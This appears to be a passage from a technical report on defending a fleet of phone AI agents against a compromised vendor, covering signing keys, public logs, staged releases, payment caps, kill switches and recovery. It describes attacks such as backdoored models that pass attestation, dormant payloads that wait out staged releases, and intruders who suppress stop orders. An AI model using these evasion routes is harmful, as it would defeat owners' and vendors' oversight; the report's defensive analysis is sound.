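The gift card theft broke none of the rules on the phone. A vendor can make such a theft harder to repeat on many phones by setting up its own systems so that no single employee, server or key can act on the whole fleet. Separate keys and public logs mainly protect software updates. Staged release slows both software updates and changes to the model or settings, while approvals, caps and separate server regions limit live commands.

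### Several keys instead of one

With threshold signing, phones accept a release only if a set number of key holders have signed it. Suppose three people each hold a key, phones require any two signatures, and each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance that thieves get at least two keys is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. Requiring all three signatures would reduce the chance to one in a million, but losing any one key would stop the vendor from sending updates, including urgent security fixes.

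The benefit depends on the keys being independent. If one administrator can reach all three, and there is a 1% chance that someone takes over that administrator's account, the risk is back to about 1%. Three keys on the same build system have the same weakness. The holders need separate accounts and equipment, and preferably separate managers.

Honest key holders can also sign a harmful file without knowing it, as SolarWinds did after attackers got into its build system. To prevent this, each holder could build the program from its source code on a separate computer and sign only if the results matched. davek's *Binaries Under Doormats* describes how the messaging app Signal similarly lets outsiders check its Android app against its published source code. But if someone has put a backdoor in the source code itself, as with Keenadu, every holder will build the same harmful program.

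The Update Framework, a published design for software update systems, combines thresholds with a division of roles. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. As The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains, each of four roles has its own keys and signs something different:

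- The root role signs a list of the keys that devices should trust for each role and how many of them must sign.
- The targets role signs a list of the files that devices may install, with each file's size and hash.
- The snapshot role signs a record of which versions of those lists are current, so that an attacker can't mix old lists with new ones.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement that identifies the current snapshot. The statement soon expires, so a device can tell if someone is hiding new updates from it.

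A phone using this design would leave the factory with the root role's public keys. To look for an update, it would read the timestamp statement, then the snapshot and then the list of files. It would download the new version and install it only if its hash matched the one on the list. The table shows, for each role, what a thief could do with enough keys to meet the threshold.

| Stolen keys | What the thief could do |
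|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates for a while |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Also offer approved files in combinations the vendor never released |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install any file |
| Root | Appoint new keys for every role, install any file and shut the vendor out |

The timestamp key must be online because a server uses it automatically, but a thief can do little with it. The other keys can stay offline. The framework forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install. According to its specification, if attackers obtain enough root keys, the vendor should assume they have installed malware on the affected machines, and safe recovery is "nearly impossible".

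The targets role can also give another party authority over only some files. On a Doubao phone, ZTE could let ByteDance use its keys to approve new versions of the assistant but not of the operating system, and could later withdraw that authority by signing a new list. Google's Fuchsia operating system uses the framework with some changes, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicles, divides the signing in much the same way.

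A vendor couldn't enforce a requirement for extra signatures through its own app alone. A thief with the app signing key could deliver a file by another route, and Android would accept it because it had the ordinary app signature. To prevent this, Android could check the extra signatures, or the vendor could split its app signing key into shares, any two of which can together produce an ordinary signature.

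Threshold signing can protect software updates and any model or settings file that the phone downloads, but not live commands. An agent that has to choose a tap every few seconds can't wait for two people to sign each one, so every tap depends on what the framework calls an online key.

### Public logs of releases

A transparency log is a public record of releases that the vendor can add to but can't delete from. Google announced such a log in *Evolving Verifiable Trust* for its Android apps released after 1 May 2026. The log also covers Mainline modules, parts of Android that Google updates separately and that run with high privileges. Google had already introduced a log for the Pixel's operating system in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* (2026).

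Google describes a signature as a "certificate of origin" and a log entry as a "certificate of intent". The difference matters when attackers get harmful software signed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that malicious installers for DAEMON Tools, a Windows program, came from the developers' own website and carried their valid signatures. A user who checked only the signature would have found nothing wrong.

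According to Google, each entry in the app log contains the hash of an app file, the hash's type, and the app's name and version number. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* describes a similar entry for each version of the Pixel's system, with the version's identifier and a hash that the phone also uses when it starts up. The logs contain no data about individual phones.

The log hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log. Google publishes that final hash in a signed file called a checkpoint. Google can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying just the neighbouring hash at each level, which lets anyone recompute the final hash. For a log of a million entries, that takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A second kind of proof shows that the log at a newer checkpoint still contains all the old entries.

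A phone could easily receive 640 bytes with each update and refuse to install anything without a valid proof. But in the procedure Google describes, the owner checks an app after installing it. They connect the phone to a computer by USB, copy the app's files, compute their hashes and run a program that looks up the hashes. In Google's example, the Google Play Services app consists of 11 files. Google also supplies a tool that checks every app on the phone, but few owners are likely to use it.

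Even a few checks would expose an unlogged update sent to everybody. If one owner in 100,000 checked on any given day, 50 owners in a fleet of 5 million phones would check on the first day, and any of them could raise the alarm. But if a spy sent the update to only 50 phones, the chance that any of their owners checked within a year would be only about 17%. If phones checked the log automatically before installing an update, none of the 50 would install it.

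Google has been working on an easier way to check the operating system. According to Android Authority's *Android 17 will soon tell you whether your OS is legit*, Pixels will be the first phones to get a screen that shows whether they are running an official version of Android. Because an altered phone could display false information about itself, the owner can also compare its information with what a second, trusted device displays. Android Authority's *Here's a closer look at how Android 17's OS verification is going* (2026) reported that this comparison did not yet work in May.

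A log can't stop a vendor from approving a bad release. On 4 December 2025, Google accidentally added an internal test package to its log. Google's *Errata* explains that the entry is permanent and presents this as evidence that nobody can rewrite the log. The mistake is also evidence that the log accepts whatever Google's release system puts into it. Google says it audits the code of Pixel releases before adding them, but an intruder who controlled enough of the release system could add a harmful release that would pass every phone's check.

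The attacker would still leave a permanent entry in the public log, and researchers could look for the file and analyze it. But the log holds only the file's hash, so they would have to get a copy from a phone or the vendor. Someone would then have to notice the backdoor, which took about 28 months with Keenadu even though one maker's firmware was available on its website.

Google keeps publishing to the log separate from signing, so a thief needs more than the signing key. Billy Lau, a security engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that the company also separates programming from building and signing, and that no single person has the access to publish an app without triggering checks. This is Google's own account, and outsiders can't verify it from the log.

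Phones also need a way to check that everyone sees the same log. An intruder who controlled the log's server and its key could show one phone a version containing a harmful release and everyone else a version without it. Outside organisations called witnesses can prevent this by comparing each new checkpoint with the last and signing the ones they have seen.

davek, who writes as a member of the team behind the logs, calls Google's log "independently witnessed". The developer guide to the app log, however, describes a connection to a public network of witnesses as something Google plans to add. Outsiders do already check the older Pixel log, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*.

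Google has said its log will list all its product apps, which should include Gemini's. Lau said work on extending the system to other developers was under way. Until it is extended or other vendors start their own logs, the owner of a Doubao phone can't use a log like Google's to check ByteDance's assistant.

### Trust in a single registry

A registry that sets the maximum permissions for many companies' agents, like the one proposed for Aura, needs the same protections as a vendor's signing key. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general security layer for agents that also relies on a registry. The registry signs a credential for each agent, stating who built it, which code it runs and what it may do. An agent can pass on only permissions it has, and local rules can only reduce these permissions.

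Zou and colleagues call the registry a single point of trust, because anyone who stole its signing key could forge a credential for any agent. They ask whether threshold signatures or a transparency log could distribute that trust, but leave the question open. They also haven't yet tested the design's security or speed under realistic conditions.

Both measures would probably help. If phones accepted a credential only with signatures from, say, a phone maker, an operating system developer and a consumer body, a thief would have to compromise all three. A public log would let ByteDance notice a credential in its assistant's name that it had never requested. Neither measure would help if the registry's members approved overly broad permissions in good faith. But the owner's local rules would still apply, so a forged credential wouldn't raise a $40 spending limit on the phone.

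Zou and colleagues also suggest several registries that recognise one another. This would limit how many agents depend on one key, but only if phones didn't trust every registry to vouch for every agent. Otherwise a thief could target the registry with the weakest protection.

### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, the vendor sends a change to a small share of phones, waits, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This works for software updates, new models, new instructions and new settings, including the kind of file that CrowdStrike sent out in 2024.

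Suppose a vendor with 5 million phones sends a harmful change to 1% of them, then 10%, then all of them. It pauses after each of the first two stages and has a 70% chance of noticing the harm each time.

| Outcome | Chance | Phones exposed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor notices at the first pause | 70% | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| The vendor notices at the second pause | 21% | 500,000 | 105,000 |
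| The vendor misses it at both pauses | 9% | 5 million | 450,000 |

The change would reach an average of 590,000 phones, compared with 5 million if the vendor sent it to everyone at once. About three-quarters of that average comes from the 9% of cases in which the vendor notices nothing, so better detection helps a lot. If the vendor had a 90% chance of noticing the problem at each pause, the average would fall to 140,000.

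The example assumes that the vendor's chance of noticing the fault at the second pause doesn't depend on what happened at the first. In practice, a fault that got past the first pause may be one that the vendor's tests can't detect. If the vendor always missed the fault at the second pause after missing it at the first, the change would reach every phone 30% of the time, and the average would rise to about 1.5 million.

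An attacker can cause this deliberately with a payload that stays dormant through both pauses and then reaches all 5 million phones. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks, and Keenadu's server waited two and a half months before sending the harmful part. A vendor could run each update on test phones with their clocks set months ahead. This might trigger a program that relies on the phone's clock, but probably not one like Keenadu, whose server controls the delay.

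Small errors can also get through the pauses. Suppose the owners of the 50,000 phones in the first stage each give the agent five tasks a day, and a new model raises the share of tasks that end in a wrong purchase from 1% to 1.1%. Errors would rise from about 2,500 a day to 2,750. The usual number would rarely vary by more than about 100, so the increase would be obvious if the vendor could count every error.

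But the vendor sees only complaints. If one victim in ten complains, it would receive about 275 complaints a day instead of 250, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need roughly ten days of complaints to be as sure as it would be after one day of full counts. A pause of a day or two is therefore too short for the vendor to detect an error this small.

An intruder who controls the release system can skip the pauses. The phones could prevent this for the files they download by enforcing the stages themselves. Each phone would wait for a randomly chosen time before installing a new release. If outside witnesses recorded when each release appeared in the public log, the phone could count from that date, and the vendor could not shorten the wait.

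That would also delay genuine security fixes while attackers were exploiting the unpatched flaws. The vendor would want a faster route for emergencies, and an intruder would try to use it. Phones could require more signatures for a fast release than for an ordinary one, perhaps including one from another company.

### Approvals, caps and regions for live commands

People can't approve an agent's taps one by one. With 5 million owners, five tasks each a day and a dozen taps per task, the vendor's servers would choose 300 million taps a day. Two-person approval, which CISA recommended after the attack on Stryker, is practical only for rare and powerful actions by staff. At a phone agent's vendor, these would include starting a task on a customer's phone, editing the standing instructions and raising a spending cap.

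The vendor could enforce the two-employee rule in its console, but an intruder who controlled the console's server could switch it off. It would be safer for the phone to require signatures from two employees' security keys before accepting any task that its owner hadn't started. The vendor could also require two signatures for edits to the instructions, checked on a separate server that the console's administrators couldn't change.

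Two-person approval fails if one person controls both accounts or the second person approves requests without reading them. It also does not stop an intruder on the model servers, who does not need the console to alter taps in tasks that owners have started.

Caps on sensitive actions cover that case if the intruder can't turn them off. One way to ensure this is to have a separate service issue permits. The phone would need a signed permit from the service before letting the agent press a payment button, and the service would issue no more than a set number, such as 2,000 a minute. To exceed the cap, an intruder would have to control both the permit service and the model servers, which choose the agent's taps. The vendor could pay another company to run the permit service.

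The phone's own software would have to recognise a payment button and ask for the permit. The service wouldn't need to know who was paying or what for, so it need not become another store of private data.

An intruder could use up all the permits and stop owners from paying through their agents. But thousands of refusals a minute would be a clear warning, and the owners could still pay by hand. A separate, lower limit for unusual purchases would slow a thief who stayed below the main cap. If the whole fleet could buy only 20 gift cards a minute, 100,000 gift card thefts would take about three and a half days instead of less than an hour. This limit works only if the phone can detect a gift card in the basket.

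A vendor can also divide its fleet into regions, each with its own servers, administrators and passwords. Suppose it splits 5 million phones into ten equal regions. An intruder with one region's passwords could reach at most 500,000 phones. If 60% of those were available, as in the earlier example, the intruder could reach 300,000. The loss would be $3 million instead of $30 million, even if the vendor reacted too slowly to save any phone in that region.

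Dividing the vendor's authority by region requires each phone to accept commands only from its own region's servers. Vendors often want phones to accept commands from other regions too, so that one region can take over when another breaks down. A vendor could instead keep a spare set of servers within each region, but this would cost more.

Regions also tend to share more than their operators intend. If staff sign in to all ten through one login system, an intruder who controls that system controls every region. If one release system installs the same model everywhere, a poisoned model will reach every region. And if all ten run the same software, an intruder who finds a flaw in one can try it on the other nine. Separate regions give the vendor time to respond, but they protect less than separate vendors would.

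### Proof of what a server is running

Remote attestation can protect phones from an intruder who replaces the software on a model server. The processor's maker builds a secret key into the chip. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with that key. The phone checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved versions. If it matches one, the phone encrypts its data so that only that software can read it.

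Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to servers that prove they are running software listed in a public log. In 2025, Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on isolated servers. Google's guide to Computer Control doesn't state whether Gemini's app automation uses Private AI Compute.

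ByteDance had not finished building remote attestation when the first Doubao phone came out. Phala, a company that sells this kind of technology, translated ByteDance's white paper on the assistant's security into English as *Doubao Phone* (2025). According to the white paper, ByteDance runs key cloud services in isolated containers that protect data while a program is using it, but is building remote attestation "over the long term". Without attestation, a phone cannot verify that its screenshots are going to such a container.

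Other companies are working on the same problem. Phala (2026) describes a joint project with OPPO, one of the phone makers that ByteDance supplies, to let AI programs in the cloud prove what they are running. Sun and Guzzo (2026), who work at TikTok, write in their slides that the goal of such a system is to prevent anyone, including the company that runs it, from seeing who users are or what they sent.

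Attestation can help keep the owner's screen private from the vendor, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that the commands sent back to the phone are harmless. Suppose an intruder adds "include a $12 gift card" to a grocery order in the task queue. The model server is running exactly the approved software, so attestation succeeds. The software decrypts the screenshots, follows the false request and returns the taps. The intruder gets the gift card even though nobody at the vendor has seen the owner's screen. A model with a backdoor would also pass attestation if the vendor had approved its hash.

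Attestation can make theft harder to notice, because if the vendor's staff can't see screens or requests, they can't check them for fraud. The vendor could put the fraud checks inside the attested software and release only totals, such as the number of gift cards bought in the past hour. But it would have to decide in advance what to count, and an investigator couldn't later look at the suspicious tasks without help from the phones' owners.

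ByteDance's white paper describes some safeguards on commands. The assistant asks for a second confirmation before six classes of high-risk action, including financial transactions and changes to permissions. A cloud service also checks the model's inputs and outputs for signs that an action departs from what the user intended. An intruder in ByteDance's cloud might be able to switch off that service, and the white paper doesn't specify whether the phone or the cloud enforces the confirmations.

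It also describes replacing account and device numbers with pseudonyms in some requests. This would make it harder for a spy on the model servers to pick out one person's phone, although screenshots often show the owner's name. Pseudonyms would not hinder a thief who wanted to rob everyone.

Attestation of the cloud also depends on genuine software on the phone. davek argues that a compromised phone can quietly replace the cloud service it is supposed to check, and calls cloud transparency without device transparency "security theater". The criticism is right about an intruder who controls the model servers and can also send updates, since a false update could remove the check. It is too strong if the intruder controls only the model servers, because the phones still run genuine software that can reject a server that fails the check.

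### Logging models and instructions

A vendor could record its models and standing instructions in a public log, just as it would its apps. If the model ran on the phone, the phone would refuse any version that wasn't in the log, as it would with any other file. A model in the cloud also needs attestation, because otherwise the phone can't verify that the server is using the logged version. xAI publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub but provides no attestation that its servers use them.

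The server would have to include the model and the instructions in the hash it signs. This is easy to get wrong, because software often loads its instructions after it has started. AgenTEE, for example, lets the agent's provider send the instructions after attestation has succeeded, so the signed hash wouldn't cover them.

If xAI had used such a system, users' devices would have rejected any server running the 3:15 a.m. edit to Grok's instructions unless the edit was logged. Logging it would have shown outsiders an unexpected change at that hour. An intruder also couldn't give special instructions to the servers for a few chosen phones without adding a public entry for those instructions.

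Some of what the model receives can't go into a public log. The vendor's software may add the user's name, location or past requests to the instructions, which differ for each user. The log could cover the fixed text and the program that fills in the rest, but an intruder might then try to put a harmful instruction into the part that varies.

Vendors may also object to publishing their instructions, because competitors could copy them and attackers could study them. They could instead log only a hash and show the text to outside auditors. The public would then know that the instructions had changed but not how. Even an auditor with the full text might misjudge its effect, and a model's parameters are harder to interpret than text. A log of models would therefore be better at exposing unauthorised changes than bad ones the vendor had approved.

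Vendors could start with the settings files they already send to phones. For example, Google could log each version of the list of apps that Gemini may operate, and Android could reject any list that wasn't in the log. This would not require attestation, and it would reveal only what Siddiqui could already read on his phone.

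## Stopping a compromise and recovering the phones

Separate keys, logs and caps can make a fleet compromise rarer and slower, but somebody still has to notice it and end it. Delay adds to the losses, since the intruder in the earlier example stole $500,000 a minute when no cap was in place.

### Noticing the same odd thing on many phones

Suppose the $12 gift card theft happens on 100,000 phones. Each owner sees a slightly high bill. The bank sees an ordinary payment to a familiar shop from the customer's own phone. The vendor can count gift card purchases across the whole fleet. But the grocery company is best placed to spot the theft, because it can see thousands of customers sending cards to the same few email addresses.

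Other attacks would show up elsewhere first. If the agent sent money through banking apps, the banks might see many customers paying the same new recipient. If the agent stopped working altogether, phone owners would notice within minutes.

The vendor's count works well against a thief who steals a lot at once. If the fleet normally buys 1,000 gift cards a day and the purchases are independent, the total will rarely be more than about 60 above or below that. An extra 100,000 cards would be obvious, but a thief could buy an extra 30 a day without standing out and make about $130,000 a year. The grocery company might still catch this thief if the cards all went to one address.

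An intruder in the vendor's backend may also be able to falsify the vendor's count. Shops' and banks' own records are harder to falsify because they don't pass through that backend. But shops and banks need a contact at the vendor who can act at any hour. The hacker who warned Doublespeed in October 2025 said he still had access in mid-December.

### The blocks of December 2025

App makers have shown that they can cut off an agent within days. ZTE launched the first Doubao phone on 1 December 2025. Three days later, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that WeChat and the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank were blocking the phone's assistant. The payment app Alipay was still closed to the agent nine months later.

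Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, was surprised at how quickly the dispute became a full blockade. ByteDance and ZTE had to withdraw some features.

The app makers were not responding to a compromise, and some had commercial reasons to keep the agent out. WeChat denied taking deliberate action and suggested that the assistant might have triggered its existing security controls. If so, those controls worked automatically.

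However, they would have been reacting to the agent's presence, which is easier to detect than misuse. In a fleet compromise, the app might have worked with the agent for months before the agent's behaviour changed. The Chinese banks reportedly couldn't tell the agent's taps from the customer's, so they could block the agent entirely but not refuse one suspicious payment. Blocking it entirely would be good enough in an emergency, if the banks could still do so after agreeing to work with the agent. They would also have to act within minutes, since the intruder in the loss example needed only an hour.

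### Who can switch the agent off

Four parties could each hold an off switch. Neither Google nor ByteDance appears to have published a design for a fleet-wide switch, so the table describes what each party could do.

| Holder | How the switch could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | It shuts down its model servers or tells every phone to stop. | An intruder in its backend may block or reverse the order. |
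| Phone maker | It sends a signed order that makes the operating system suspend the agent. | It covers only its own phones and may depend on the vendor for a warning. |
| App maker | It refuses to work while the agent is present. | It protects only its own app and has to be able to detect the agent. |
| User | They turn the agent off in the phone's settings. | Most won't know they need to until somebody tells them. |

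The vendor's switch is the fastest way to reach the whole fleet, but also the easiest for the intruder to sabotage. Suppose staff press a button in their console, and the session service passes the order to stop to each phone. An intruder who controls that service could discard the order and report that all 5 million phones had stopped. Staff could still disconnect the servers, but if the intruder had already sent out a harmful update, the phones might take commands from a different server.

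The stop order should come from separate servers with separate keys, and the phone's operating system should check it. An intruder might still be able to block the order. A safer design would let the agent pay or change accounts only while the phone holds a recent signed statement that the service is in good order. If the statements stop arriving, these actions stop too. The Update Framework's timestamp role uses the same idea to detect when someone is hiding updates.

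Suppose each statement lasts 15 minutes, and staff stop issuing them 20 minutes into the attack in the loss example. The last statement expires at minute 35, so the intruder can reach at most 1.75 million phones instead of 3 million. The loss is at most $17.5 million instead of $30 million. With five-minute statements, the loss is at most $12.5 million.

A phone that loses contact by accident would also block the agent from paying. This matters little if the agent's model runs in the cloud, because the agent can't work without a connection anyway. If the model runs on the phone, the agent could go on doing harmless tasks, and the owner could pay by hand.

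### The cost of a false alarm

Staff will often have to decide whether to stop the agent before they are sure an attack is real. If 5 million owners each make a payment through the agent every five days, a needless one-hour stop would affect about 42,000 payments. At $1 of inconvenience per payment, the total would be about $42,000. In a real attack, with the cap of 2,000 payments a minute, the attacker would steal $1.2 million in that hour. Stopping the agent would therefore be worthwhile even if staff thought the chance of a real attack was only 4%.

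A stop would be much harder on a disabled person who relies on the agent to use their phone. Frequent false alarms might also make staff reluctant to act. A stop can last far longer than an hour. Kaseya kept its hosted service offline for more than a week, though it found no intruder in it.

Someone could also abuse the switch, for example by turning off every agent and demanding a ransom. The vendor can limit the damage by letting the switch suspend the agent but not lock or wipe the phone. One employee on duty should be able to stop payments, but restarting them should take two people. An employee who stops payments by mistake then causes only an interruption, and an intruder with one stolen account can't restart payments after a genuine stop.

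### Withdrawing a release or a key

After stopping the agent, the vendor has to remove whatever caused the harm. It can restore a model's old instructions on its own servers in minutes. A harmful app takes longer to remove because the vendor has to give the app's old code a higher version number before Android will accept it, and each phone then has to install it.

If a thief has the app signing key, the vendor also has to replace it. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android has allowed this since version 9, and the new version of the app carries a chain of certificates linking the old key to the new one. The app can also specify how far phones should still trust each old key, according to a note in the e Foundation's copy of the Android code. After a theft, the vendor would want to withdraw that trust.

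Which key a phone checks depends on its version of Android:

- Android 8.1 and older versions ignore the chain and always check the original key, according to DoveRunner's *APK Signature Scheme v3 Key Rotation Verification Guide*, from a company that sells app security.
- Android 9 to 12 can follow the chain. But Android's standard signing library by default uses the new key only for Android 13 and later, so the original key still signs the app for these phones.
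- Android 13 and later versions switch to the new key when they install an app signed with it.

A vendor that supports old phones may therefore have to keep using the stolen key for them, and the thief can still sign updates that those phones will accept. The double signature introduced with Android 17 doesn't protect them either, because older versions of Android ignore it.

Even on a new phone, the change doesn't take effect until the new version of the app is installed. No central authority can cancel the old certificate everywhere. OpenAI had an advantage when it replaced its Mac certificate because it could block new notarizations under the old one. If 95% of a fleet of 5 million phones installed the new version within a month, 250,000 would still accept a fake version of the app signed with the old key, though the thief would have to find a way to deliver it.

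In the worst case, a thief changes the key before the vendor does and shuts the vendor out. Owners who had installed the thief's version would have to remove it, which usually deletes the app's data, and then install a genuine copy. If the agent came preloaded, the phone's maker might have to replace it through a system update.

### Telling users and the authorities

The vendor should warn users through a channel that the intruder doesn't control. The intruder might be able to block or alter a notice in the agent's app, so the phone's maker could show the warning through the operating system, and banks could contact their customers. Criminals will probably send false warnings too, so a genuine one should tell people where to find instructions without asking them to follow a link.

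The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send these reports by set deadlines to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
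| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The reporting period starts when the company is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that an exploited flaw or severe incident exists, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The company must also inform affected users, but the law sets no specific number of hours for this. If the company is too slow, the national team may inform users itself. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that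 the duty also covers products that their makers no longer support.

The EU may change where companies file these reports. A proposal called the Digital Omnibus would affect the Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed a national reporting point in each country. But Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November that negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament's position, so the September rules remained in force.

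A phone agent's cloud service almost certainly falls under the Act if the vendor developed it for the agent. The Act covers remote processing that the product's manufacturer designed or had designed, and that the product needs for one of its functions. A server that chooses an agent's taps fits that description. Coverage is less clear if a phone manufacturer sells an agent under its own name but relies on another company's general-purpose model, because the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

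The European Commission's guidance, which isn't legally binding, does not count build systems and the servers that distribute updates as part of a product's remote processing, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). But a manufacturer may still have to report an attack on them. A passage of the Act reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* gives malicious code in a company's channel for security updates as an example of a severe incident.

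A report filed 24 hours after discovery would come too late to stop a theft that takes an hour. It could still help other vendors, such as those that use the same poisoned library.

China's deadlines are shorter. Under rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report incidents classed as "relatively major" or worse, and other network operators have four, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An incident meets that threshold if, for example, it affects the personal information of more than a million citizens, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). ByteDance's fleet of at most about 230,000 phones would probably not reach that number, though an incident might qualify in another way. In *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, Latham & Watkins instead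 interprets the deadlines as applying to incidents of any severity.

On 16 October 2026, three US government agencies published ten practices for responding to AI incidents. According to Legal 500, the practices are voluntary and cover incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced AI, so they don't directly address agents on customers' phones. Listed companies such as Stryker must tell investors about serious incidents, but these disclosures do little to help a phone's owner.

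### Recovering accounts

Recovery depends on how the intruder got in. If the intruder only sent live commands, the phone's software may be unchanged, and a factory reset would achieve little. The damage is in the owner's accounts, where the intruder may have changed a password or added a recovery address. If the intruder replaced the operating system, a factory reset may not remove the harmful version, so the phone's maker has to supply a clean copy.

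Recovery is harder because many people use the compromised phone to prove who they are. A bank may send a code to the phone or ask the owner to approve a login in the bank's app. An intruder who could read the screen and tap may already have used such a code to register another device. The owner's email is often open on the phone too, and anyone who controls that email account can reset the passwords of other accounts.

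Owners should therefore start from a different device that they trust. They should secure their email first, by ending all other sessions and checking the recovery addresses, and then their bank account. Someone who resets the phone before doing this may lose the codes they need to log in, as happened to the Stryker employee in Australia. They may also erase the phone's record of what the agent did. A physical security key or a printed set of recovery codes would help, but owners have to set these up before an attack.

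Banks would struggle to help everyone individually. If each of the 600,000 victims in the loss example needed 20 minutes of a bank employee's time, 1,000 employees working eight hours a day would need 25 days to help them all. It would be faster for the vendor to give banks and shops the times of the attack and a list of the affected accounts. Shops could then cancel unused gift cards, and banks could refund suspicious payments in bulk. To separate these from genuine purchases, they would need records the intruder could not have altered, such as a protected log on each phone.
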